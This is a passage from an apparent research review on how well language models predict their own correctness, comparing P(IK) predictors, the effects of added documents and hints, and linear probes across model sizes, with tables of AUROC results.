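Ranking improved with size in both families, as in 2022, but only slightly for a nine- or tenfold increase in parameters. With about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the Qwen gain is probably real, but the Llama gain could be chance. The two Llama models also come from different releases. Qwen3-8B, predicting its own correctness, reached 0.756, close to the 72-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to ranking performance.

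Calibration error was slightly higher for the large models here, though all the errors are small and training choices can change them by much more. When Xiao and colleagues varied the batch size for a predictor that was also given the answer, its calibration error was 0.146 with batches of 1, 0.025 with batches of 16 and 0.102 with batches of 128.

The same experiments show why accuracy is a bad way to compare predictors across model sizes. The predictor for Qwen2.5-7B was roughly 73% accurate, and the one for Qwen2.5-72B was 83% accurate. But Qwen2.5-72B answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would have been just as accurate.

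Studies that train models to decline questions also report gains with size. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. They then fine-tuned chat models to answer the known questions and refuse the rest. Llama-2-70b-chat handled 5.8% more questions properly than Llama-2-7b-chat. Some of this gain may come from the larger model knowing more of the answers, which gave the two models different mixes of questions to answer and refuse.

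*R-Tuning* (2023) tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and found that average precision rose steadily with size. Average precision is higher when a model ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones, but it also tends to rise when more of the answers are correct. Greater accuracy may not explain the whole gain, because the average precision of ordinary fine-tuned models fell with size on two of the tests. Both studies trained models to decide whether to answer, so they provide little evidence on whether larger models give better probabilities.

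Linear probes don't require retraining the whole model, but the evidence that larger models do better is weaker for them. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found a negligible difference between Llama models with three and eight billion parameters.

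## What happens when source material or hints are added

Kadavath and colleagues also kept the question the same and changed the text before it. During training on trivia, the prompt gave the model no information about the subject beyond the question, so it had to answer from memory. If an encyclopedia article comes first, the model may be able to copy the answer from it, so it should answer correctly more often. The researchers checked whether P(IK) also rose, without further training.

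Adding an article does not change how obscure a subject is, so any change in the score must come from the added text. It is harder to tell which feature of the text caused the change.

### The rodeo question and other trivia

One of the test questions was "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" The 52-billion-parameter predictor gave it a P(IK) of 18%. When Kadavath and colleagues placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%.

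The article's first sentence contains the answer, but it also repeats most of the question's wording, including the year. The predictor's score could therefore rise because the article gives the answer or merely because it shares words with the question.

The researchers then compared P(IK) with and without source material across TriviaQA, which supplies relevant Wikipedia documents with its questions. In the prompt, they presented the article as background material, followed by the question. They cut very long articles to 7,000 tokens so that both would fit in the model's context. Adding an article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more.

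Kadavath and colleagues presume that the answer is easier to find in a short article. That is plausible, but cutting a long article may also remove the part with the answer. Another possible explanation is that long prompts look less like the training examples, and predictors trained on trivia tended to give unfamiliar tasks scores that were too low.

### Hints for math problems

The hint experiment used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In one problem, a class needs 400 points to go on a trip, and the task is to find how many more points it needs. The hint shows how to calculate each student's points, add them to get 255, and subtract that from 400 to get 145. A complete hint is therefore a full solution, including the final answer.

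Kadavath and colleagues shortened the hints to several fractions of their full length and scored the problems with the two 52-billion-parameter predictors, one trained on trivia and the other on four tasks. Longer hints generally raised P(IK), and the four-task predictor responded more consistently, especially to partial hints.

They also gave the four-task predictor wrong and irrelevant hints. The wrong hints were solutions sampled from the 52-billion-parameter model that reached an incorrect answer, and the irrelevant hints were written for other problems. Wrong hints produced lower P(IK) than correct ones, but the researchers describe the predictor as "partially fooled" by them. Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK).

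The score drops when the hints are irrelevant, so adding text doesn't automatically raise it. The gap in scores between correct and wrong hints suggests that the predictor learned something about the quality of the reasoning. However, the model wrote the wrong hints and the correct ones came from elsewhere, so differences in style could explain part of the gap.

How P(IK) responds to wrong hints matters most for a system that searches for documents, because documents can be wrong. A model that reads a wrong solution may well repeat the solution's conclusion. If so, the hint lowers the model's success rate, and P(IK) should fall below its level with no hint.

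### Which controls the 2022 study ran

A rise in P(IK) could mean that the predictor recognises a usable answer in the text, or only that the text is on the right subject. Four checks help to separate these:

| Check | What it tests | Run with articles in 2022? | Run with hints in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | Whether any added text raises the score | No | Yes |
| Related text without the answer | Whether the right subject is enough | No | Partly, with shortened hints |
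| Related text with a wrong answer | Whether any apparent answer is enough | No | Yes |
| Success rate with the same text | Whether the score moves as far as it should | No | No |

Shortened hints are only a partial check, because P(IK) should rise somewhat when half a solution is given. A stricter check for trivia would use an article about the right hall of fame with the founding date and state removed.

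The biggest gap is the lack of success rates. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* points out that the 2022 study did not relate the change in P(IK) to the change in accuracy. P(IK) probably moved in the right direction, but the experiment doesn't show whether it moved by the right amount. For the rodeo question, a score of 78% would be too low if the model almost always copied "Idaho" from the article, and too high if it often failed to find the answer there.

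### How added text changes accuracy

Later experiments show that added text helps much more when it contains the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) took TriviaQA questions that four models kept getting wrong and added one sentence from the evidence documents, chosen by a standard keyword-based ranking method. The models then answered correctly in 90 of 111 cases where the sentence contained the answer, and in 20 of 330 where it didn't.

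Related sentences that didn't contain the answer also cut accuracy on questions the models had been getting right, from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model. A predictor that raised its score for any text on the right subject would raise it on these questions even though accuracy fell.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, made a similar comparison with whole documents. They tested six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA questions, using correct, incorrect and irrelevant documents. The correct document came with the question and was summarised if it was long. To make the incorrect document, GPT-4o replaced every reference to the answer with a plausible wrong answer and left the rest unchanged. The irrelevant document came from a different question.

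The models answered 44–75% of questions correctly with no document, 82–91% with the correct one, and 30–41% with the incorrect one. Irrelevant documents lowered the accuracy of every model, from 71% to 58% for Llama 3 8B and from 44% to 29% for Qwen 2.5 3B. If math hints affect accuracy in a similar way, P(IK) should fall when irrelevant or incorrect hints are added. Kadavath and colleagues found that it fell with irrelevant hints but rose with incorrect ones.

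A document can also help with a question that the model already answers correctly. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) studied such questions across three models and four datasets. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved documents to the prompt. Relevant documents made the models' answers significantly more probable in 7 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, including all three models on TriviaQA. For example, a model that gives the right answer in 6 of 10 samples may give it in 9 of 10 with a document, even though its most likely answer stays the same. Some rise in P(IK) is therefore appropriate even for questions the model already answers correctly.

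### Asking for confidence with a document in place

Liu and colleagues also asked four of the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 before answering, with each kind of document in the prompt. They counted how often a model was more confident with the correct document than with a bad one. For comparison, they did the same with confidence stated after answering and with a score computed from the model's internals. These are the averages for the four models:

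| Correct document scored higher than | Stated before answering | Stated after answering | Score from internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant document | 78.6% | 65.9% | 84.3% |
| Incorrect document | 21.4% | 19.9% | 79.2% |

The models usually stated more confidence with the correct document than with an irrelevant one. But with the incorrect document, they stated at least as much confidence almost four times out of five, even though that document led them to answer most questions wrong.

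The 21.4% figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected by chance, because a model that writes "100" both times counts as a failure. Such ties are likely when a model uses only a few round numbers. The result shows that stated confidence was rarely higher with the correct document, but not that it was usually higher with the incorrect one.

The score from the model's internals does much better, but it can be computed only after the model has written its answer, because it uses two measurements that are each averaged over the answer's tokens. The first compares the hidden state for each token with the parts of the document that received the most attention, to estimate how much the answer draws on the document. The second measures how much the model's feedforward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts, change its prediction of the next token. The score is the first measurement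 minus a rescaled version of the second.

Another part of *LLM Microscope* is closer to P(IK). Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states from which the model produces the first token of its answer. These states depend only on the prompt. On TriviaQA, the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.77 across the six models, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for confidence stated before answering. But these tests used no documents, so they don't show whether the classifiers' scores would rise and fall with the success rate when a document changes it.

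The wording of the request also matters. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models hints over several turns and sometimes replaced an informative hint with an uninformative placebo. P(True) partly measured how many turns had passed, especially in a guessing game. A related score, based on asking whether the information so far is sufficient to establish the answer, fell after placebo hints. Both scores concern an answer the model has already given, but the comparison still shows why a rise in confidence over successive hints needs a placebo control.

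### Enough information is not the same as correct information

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. An article that wrongly places the rodeo hall of fame in Texas would count as sufficient, and a model that relied on it would answer incorrectly.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" condition, a search system ranked all five passages highly, but none contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one passage supported a wrong answer and the other four contained no answer. Setiawan instructed the models to use only the passages and to abstain if these did not contain enough information.

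When the passage lacked the answer, the models attempted at most 1% of the questions. So even small models can detect that a passage on the right subject doesn't contain the answer, at least when the instructions are explicit. When the passage was misleading, they attempted between 14% and 74%, depending on the model and dataset. Across all the methods Setiawan tried, about 60% of the answers to misleading passages repeated the planted error and only 4% were correct.

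Asking the models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the average rate of answering misleading questions only from 41.6% to 37.8%, which makes sense because the passages did contain enough information for an answer. Comparing the answer with one the model gave from memory lowered the rate to 13.3%, but also cut the share of questions answered with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. The models' memories were a weak check, since they got only 12% of the questions in the misleading test right without passages.

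These were decisions to answer or abstain, which are cruder than a probability, and the models were small. But the results suggest that a test of P(IK) needs to include documents with text that looks like an answer but is not correct. Otherwise, a predictor could pass every test with irrelevant or incomplete documents and still give a high score whenever a document contains such text.

Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Sometimes the model already knew the answer, and sometimes it could fill in a missing step or had only two options to guess between. Labeling the context "sufficient" or "insufficient" therefore can't replace the success rate as a target for P(IK).

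The same models declined fewer questions when they had documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of this drop is appropriate, because the documents made more questions answerable. But when the documents didn't contain enough information, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined.

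Joren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from the model's confidence in its answer and a label showing whether the context was sufficient. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts, the system answered more accurately with both inputs than with confidence alone. The label helped because the models' confidence did not fully reflect whether the context was sufficient.

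A document may also cover only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions for which a model should answer some parts and abstain on others. A single P(IK) score can't distinguish between those parts. If an article gives a museum's location but not its founder, a score of 0.5 for a question about both doesn't show that the founder is the missing part.

### Training on different amounts of evidence

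A system that searches for information needs a new estimate of P(IK) each time it finds something, because its initial confidence reflects what the model can do unaided, not what the retrieved text left out. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence without documents could predict the effect of adding them. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.74 for predicting whether the first passage would help, but only 0.44 to 0.58, close to guessing, for predicting whether going from one passage to five would help.

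*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* builds several evidence states for each problem, where an evidence state is the information available at a given moment. It then trains a predictor on the model's success rate in each state.

If a problem's success rate rises from p₁ to p₂ when evidence arrives, the predictor's score should rise from c₁ to c₂ by the same amount:

c₂ − c₁ = p₂ − p₁.

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated even if its score doesn't change when a source document is added. Suppose every problem in a test has a success rate of 0.1 without its document and 0.9 with it, and the predictor always outputs 0.5. Counting each problem once with its document and once without, the average success rate is also 0.5, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

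To expose this failure, the paper splits a predictor's squared error into two parts. The first is the error in the problem's average score, which is zero here because both averages are 0.5. The second depends on the gaps between changes in score and changes in success. For two states, it is a quarter of the squared gap, or 0.8² / 4 = 0.16. This is the predictor's entire error, and only a score that changes with the evidence can reduce it.

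One dataset, MuSiQue, has questions that require three facts from three paragraphs. The researchers replaced missing paragraphs with related but unhelpful ones, so every version of a question had three paragraphs, except the version with the question alone. The predictor therefore couldn't use the number of paragraphs to estimate how complete the evidence was.

For example, one question asks when the party that Alaska generally supports took control of the body that sets the rules of the US House and Senate. The first paragraph of source material shows that the party is the Republicans, the second that the body is the Senate, and the third that the Republicans regained the Senate in January 2015. With only the first two paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B got all ten sampled answers wrong. Its predicted chance of answering correctly was 0.50 before training and 0.02 after. With all three, its success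 rate was 0.20, and the trained predictor estimated 0.19.

The average results are similar. For questions in which each fact is needed to look up the next, the success rate with the first two paragraphs was 0.06, compared with a score of 0.71 from the untrained model and 0.16 from the trained one. The untrained model raised its score for relevant facts that did not yet lead to an answer, and training corrected most of this error.

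The other two datasets contain medical cases, in which the states combine a patient's history with different examinations and tests. In one case, a newborn has Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy can confirm. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with the history and an X-ray, and in all 10 when the biopsy was added. Adding the biopsy raised the trained score from 0.51 to 0.97, while the untrained score barely changed, from 0.99 to 1.00. With the history alone, the trained score was 0.50 but the success rate was 0.20, so the trained predictor was still too confident.

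To measure this across each dataset, the researchers took pairs of states for the same problem and calculated the correlation between the change in score and the change in success. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two changes rise and fall together perfectly. The table gives the figures before and after training:

| Model | MIMIC (emergency patients) | MedQA (exam cases) | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
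| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.31 → 0.46 | 0.45 → 0.52 | 0.34 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.37 → 0.63 | 0.36 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.47 | 0.43 → 0.63 |

Training helped in every case, but the correlations are still well below 1, especially for the medical cases, and they don't show a general improvement with size. Among the trained Qwen models, the correlation rises with size on MuSiQue but not on the medical datasets, and the largest model also comes from a newer release. Kadavath and colleagues report the rodeo score and the hint results only for their 52-billion-parameter predictor, so those results can't show a trend with size.

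The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B for the same number of steps, but only on problems with complete evidence, and tested it on all the states. Like the 2022 predictor, this copy was trained without any variation in the amount of evidence. Its correlation on MuSiQue was 0.53, compared with 0.36 before training and 0.67 for the copy trained on all states. On MedQA, it also achieved more than half of the improvement that training on all states produced, but on MIMIC it achieved almost none. So a predictor can learn to respond to changes in evidence without training on them, as Kadavath and colleagues found, but how well this works depends on the task.

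A MuSiQue paragraph could be unhelpful, but the researchers did not plant wrong answers or include other false evidence in the experiments. It is not known whether this training would protect a predictor from the misleading passages in Setiawan's test.

### Stored knowledge and knowledge in the prompt

The predictor was trained on questions that the model had to answer from stored knowledge, yet its score also rose when the prompt contained a relevant article or a useful hint. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that how models store long-term memory is related to how they use information in their context, which would mean "a connection between learning and in-context learning".

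The results fit that idea, but a simpler explanation also fits the trivia results. The value head's score comes from the last token before the answer, where the model is already computing probabilities for the answer's first word. If the model has an answer available, those probabilities will tend to concentrate on one word, whether the answer came from memory or from an article. Sok and colleagues found that the spread of these probabilities predicts success on trivia fairly well. A value head that had learned to use this spread would respond to both sources, even if the model handled them by separate mechanisms.

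If this explanation is right, articles containing a wrong answer should also produce high scores, since a wrong answer can make the model just as certain of its first word. The explanation works less well for the math hints, because a GSM8K response begins with reasoning and its first word is weak evidence of whether the final number will be right.

The score rises both when the model has stored the relevant fact and when an article supplies it, but this can't establish that the same mechanism is responsible. A stronger test would be to find the features of the hidden state that the predictor uses for stored facts, change them, and see whether the score still responds to an article.

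The context experiments also can't show that P(IK) measures self-knowledge. An article that contains the answer makes a question easier for almost any model, so a predictor that only estimates general difficulty should raise its score too. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* provides evidence that an outside model can predict another model's success well. It trained Qwen models to predict how often Kimi K2.6 would succeed with each set of evidence, without showing them Kimi K2.6's answers. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat Kimi K2.6's own Brier score on all three datasets, while the four-billion-parameter one did much worse.

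## Linear probes on questions of fact

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model to predict P(IK), so the training may have created some of the predictor's skill. A linear probe leaves the model frozen, so if the probe works, the information it needs was already in the hidden states.

That information may still be about the question rather than the model's knowledge, since a hidden state also reflects the topic, the wording and how famous the people mentioned are. A working probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

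### Finding a direction by averaging

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. For each question, they saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, then had the model answer at temperature 0 and marked the answer right or wrong. They averaged the hidden states for the questions the model got right (μ_true) and for those it got wrong (μ_false). The difference between the two averages is a direction:

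w = μ_true − μ_false.

The score of a new question with hidden state h is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The score is the position of the new state along the line that joins the averages, with positive scores on the "correct" side.

For example, suppose hidden states had only two entries, and the averages were (4, 2) for right answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A question with the state (3, 2) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 2), so its score is (0.5 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 1.9. The two averages score 2.5 and −2.5, so this question looks like one the model will get right. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

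These scores are not probabilities, so the researchers measured only how well they rank questions, using AUROC, and did not test calibration.

The researchers first compared layers on 10,000 trivia questions to choose which layer's hidden states to use, then set those questions aside. The early layers predicted success poorly, and the AUROC levelled off around the middle of each network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

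### From trivia to cities, birth years and medals

The study covered six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used TriviaQA to find each model's direction, then tested it on five other question sets. Three cover the countries that cities are in, the birth years of notable people, and the countries that won particular Olympic events. The other two are plain arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. None is multiple choice, so lucky guesses are rare.

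The researchers compared the probe with two alternatives. For a text-only baseline, they used a separate embedding model from OpenAI to turn each question into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether a given language model would answer correctly. The classifier learned from that model's past results but had no access to its internals. The other alternative was each model's stated confidence, as a percentage. These are the AUROC scores for two of the six models:

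| Model | Method | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probe | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text only | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.528 | 0.558 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated confidence | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Probe | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
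| Llama 3.3 70B | Text only | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.568 | 0.449 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.913 | 0.598 |

On trivia, the text-only baseline beat the probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, and that exception arose only because the table uses logistic regression as the text classifier. A more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, beat the probe for all six models and reached 0.853 for Llama 3.3 70B. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of graded trivia questions can therefore predict these models' results on more trivia without using their internal activations.

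On new subjects, leaving out GSM8K, the probe beat the logistic-regression baseline in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. The decision trees, which had done best on trivia, did worse than logistic regression in most of these tests. These results make sense for a set like the city questions, which differ only in the name. Learning which trivia topics are hard helps a classifier little there, but the language model's hidden state may reflect whether a name such as Hungerford appeared in its training data.

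The transfer results are the study's best evidence that the hidden states contain information that is hard to get from the question's text alone. But the comparison changes the classifier as well as the input. The difference-of-means method used on the hidden states is much less able to fit quirks of the trivia set than the logistic regression and decision trees used on the OpenAI embeddings. Applying difference-of-means to the embeddings too would have shown how much of the advantage came from the hidden states. Embeddings are also only one way to predict success from outside the model, and another language model's hidden states might work better.

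No method did well on GSM8K, perhaps because solving a problem in several steps depends on different signals from recalling a fact.

Outside GSM8K, stated confidence beat the probe only once, when Llama 3.3 70B did arithmetic (AUROC 0.913 against 0.835). The choice of layer explains this at least in part. The researchers had chosen layer 76 because it worked best on trivia, but a probe at layer 32 reached 0.979 on arithmetic. They identified layer 32 from the arithmetic results themselves, so 0.979 isn't a fair score for the method. It does show that the information was present in the model at a different layer.

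### How much data the probe needs, and how far one direction goes

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results from as few as 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540. One person could grade 160 short answers by hand in a few hours, which is far less work than the 2022 method required.

A user who wants to act on the scores also needs a cutoff, and cutoffs transferred badly. The trivia direction for Ministral 8B ranked city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but a cutoff chosen on trivia sorted only 50.0% of them correctly into successes and failures. A direction and cutoff fitted to city questions sorted 77.4% correctly. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained predictor had similar trouble on arithmetic.

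The researchers also trained directions on each of the other datasets. Most of these directions were close to perpendicular to one another, as you would expect if each dataset had its own clues to success. The directions for cities and birth years were more similar to each other and to the trivia direction. The trivia direction transferred best overall, probably because the trivia questions are too varied for one narrow clue to work on all of them. So the results don't support the idea that a model has a single "correctness direction" that any set of questions would reveal.

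### Where "I don't know" falls

Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. Their scores on these questions were at the far negative end of the direction, lower than on questions they attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction may also represent confidence, with a model abstaining only when its confidence is very low.

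The labeling partly explains this. The researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so those questions contributed to the average for wrong answers. That doesn't explain why they lie further out than the failed attempts. A probe trained this way could also get part of its AUROC from predicting abstention.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested how much refusals contribute to a probe's advantage over classifiers that use only the question's text. With Llama 3.2 3B, the probe predicted correctness better than those classifiers did. About 83% of its advantage remained when Kazei left refusals out of the test, so they explain only a small part of the advantage in that model.

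The most extreme scores for birth years could reflect the model's confidence or, more simply, how famous the person is. Among the questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A. A. Milne had one of the highest scores among the wrong answers, because the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. A detector of famous names would produce much the same list, including the high score for Milne.

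Researchers can test whether such directions affect what a model does by changing its hidden state. Kazei found directions that separate upcoming refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Pushing the hidden state along them made both models begin every answer like a refusal, but only about a third of Qwen's answers became real refusals. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) pushed the hidden states of seven models along directions that separated right answers from wrong ones. This corrected none of the wrong answers, which is unsurprising because a signal that the model doesn't know Milne's birth year doesn't supply the year.

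### The claim that larger models have a stronger signal

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that the signal was strongest and most consistent in Llama 3.3 70B, and suggest that larger models may predict their own correctness better. They also list as a limitation that they tested only one 70-billion-parameter model. The closest model for comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, comes from an earlier release and, unlike the larger one, is not tuned to follow instructions. Any difference between the two could come from size, tuning or other changes between releases.

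Even taken at face value, the comparison is mixed. The larger Llama has a higher AUROC than the smaller one on trivia, cities and medals, but a lower one on birth years, arithmetic and GSM8K. The gain is 0.022 on trivia and much larger on cities (0.732 to 0.880), but Mistral 7B also scores 0.880 on cities with a tenth of the parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model clearly outscores all the others only on medals, where it scores 0.770 and they score between 0.586 and 0.680.

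Across families, the trivia scores don't rise steadily with size. The four models with seven or eight billion parameters score between 0.734 and 0.804. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, the second-largest model, scores 0.735, almost the lowest of all.

The larger model's directions also transferred well between more pairs of datasets than any other model's, and the larger models needed fewer examples to reach their best scores. These findings suggest a cleaner signal at larger sizes, but both are based on the same few models.

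### A cleaner comparison of sizes

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, used a better set of models for this question: four sizes of Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data at every size, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They turned facts about football players, movies, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata into unfinished statements such as "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is". A linear probe used the hidden state at the last token to predict whether the model "knew" the fact or had "forgotten" it.

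Tamoyan and colleagues based these labels on where each token of the right answer ranked among all the tokens the model could have written next, not on whether the model's answer was correct. A fact is "known" if more of its answer's tokens rank in the top 500 than in the bottom 30%, and "forgotten" if more rank in the bottom 30%. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the top 500 is roughly the top 1%. If the correct city ranks 400th, the fact counts as known, although the model would name a different city. The probe therefore separates facts whose right answer is at least a candidate from facts whose right answer the model gives a very low probability. This is probably easier than predicting whether the model will answer correctly.

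The test AUROC was 0.551 for Pythia 70M, 0.842 for Pythia 1.4B, 0.857 for Pythia 6.9B and 0.846 for Pythia 12B. Almost all the improvement came by 1.4 billion parameters, and the differences after that are smaller than the paper's standard deviations (about 0.05). Gemma 2 scored 0.896 with two billion parameters and 0.903 with nine billion. The smaller Gemma did better than Pythia 12B, which is six times its size, so something other than parameter count matters a good deal.

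Some of this AUROC comes from the kind of question. Gemma 2 2B knew 67% of the facts about movies but only 31% of those about football players. By the published counts, a predictor given only the category would get an AUROC of about 0.67. The relation a question asks about probably helps too, since any model is likely to have a movie's correct genre among its top 500 tokens. Tamoyan and colleagues compared their probes with chance but not with a text-only classifier. But the probe must be doing more than recognising famous names, because about half of the 3,669 people, movies, cities and songs had some facts that Gemma 2 2B knew and others it had forgotten.

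### One experiment, two size trends

Tamoyan and colleagues also report how far each probe's accuracy exceeds a simple baseline, and this measure rises steadily with size. The baseline amounts to always guessing "forgotten", the more common label for every Pythia model:

| Pythia model | AUROC | Probe accuracy | Always guessing "forgotten" | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
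| 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |

Probe accuracy did not rise with size, and it was lowest for the 12-billion-parameter model. The gain grew because larger models know more of the facts, so guessing "forgotten" is right less often. AUROC doesn't depend on how common each label is, so it is the better measure here. In line with the AUROC results, the researchers conclude that a model has to reach a threshold size before the signal appears, but that the strength of the signal is not proportional to size.

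They found a similar pattern over the course of training when they tested copies of Pythia 1.4B saved every 5,000 steps, up to step 143,000. On the untrained model, the probe did no better than the baseline. Accuracy then rose quickly and levelled off early, although it improved more gradually on the test facts than on those used to train the probe. The finished model's probe beat the baseline by only about three percentage points on average, so any late improvement would be hard to see. AUROC at each step would have been more informative.

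Tamoyan and colleagues also changed the text around the statement without retraining the probe. For Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 82.0% on the original statements. It fell to about 80% when they put the name in quotation marks, to 79.1% when they added an unrelated sentence about a cat, and to 75.6% when they stated the fact as a question first. It fell the most, to 65.0%, when they added other facts about the same subject, such as a movie's release year before a statement about its director.

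These changes test whether the probe is robust, not whether P(IK) rises when a model receives useful evidence. The last result matters for both, because a search would typically return other facts about a movie, and those facts disturbed the probe far more than the mention of a cat did. Part of the drop may be legitimate if the added facts changed what the model could recall.

### Checking the threshold with real answers

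Roy and colleagues tested some of the same Pythia models on 500 TriviaQA questions, labeled by whether the model answered correctly. Just before the first answer token, the AUROC was 0.481 for Pythia 160M, 0.631 for 410M, 0.663 for 1.4B and 0.603 for 6.9B. The AUROC again rose with model size and then stopped improving. With so few questions, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the drop from 1.4B to 6.9B could be chance.

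The threshold is less clear in other model families. GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, scored 0.619, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B's 0.630. Roy and colleagues describe models below 400 million parameters as having no reliable signal, but that description fits Pythia 160M much better than GPT-2 Small.

The Qwen score also depends heavily on the probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got 0.758 from the same model on the same dataset. Roy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to at least 97 features using only about 400 training questions, so their probes may have overfitted. Averaging worked well with 160 questions. Low scores in the Roy study may therefore be due more to the probes than to the models.

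Kazei's results suggest that a model's family can matter more than its size. Kazei measured how many percentage points more accurate a probe was than the best of four classifiers that used only information about the question. On two sets of factual questions, this margin was 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B and much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B. The margin for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model, differed from the smaller Qwen's by less than two points. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Such training might strengthen the signal, but comparing these models can't establish that.

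There is also some evidence of a plateau in larger models, though it comes from confidence measured after the model answers. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested how well the confidence of Qwen2.5 models separated their right multiple-choice answers from their wrong ones. On science questions, the AUROC was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.78 at 7 billion and 0.81 at 72 billion, with no steady rise in between. Each figure comes from only 200 questions.

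### Before and after the answer

The strongest recent evidence for steady growth comes from Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*. HARISSA is a system that decides how much computation to spend on a question and whether to pass it to a person. It uses one probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which gives P(IK), and another on the hidden state at the end of the answer, which gives P(True). The researchers fitted both probes for four sizes of Qwen 3.5, using two sets of medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA) and a set of reasoning puzzles (BBH). All the questions were multiple choice, and the models wrote some reasoning before choosing. The table gives the AUROC before and after the answer:

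| Model | MedQA, before | MedQA, after | MedMCQA, before | MedMCQA, after | BBH, before | BBH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.604 | 0.777 | 0.615 | 0.720 | 0.702 | 0.822 |
| 4B | 0.679 | 0.836 | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.897 |
| 9B | 0.650 | 0.819 | 0.681 | 0.738 | 0.824 | 0.875 |
| 27B | 0.745 | 0.851 | 0.727 | 0.780 | 0.830 | 0.881 |

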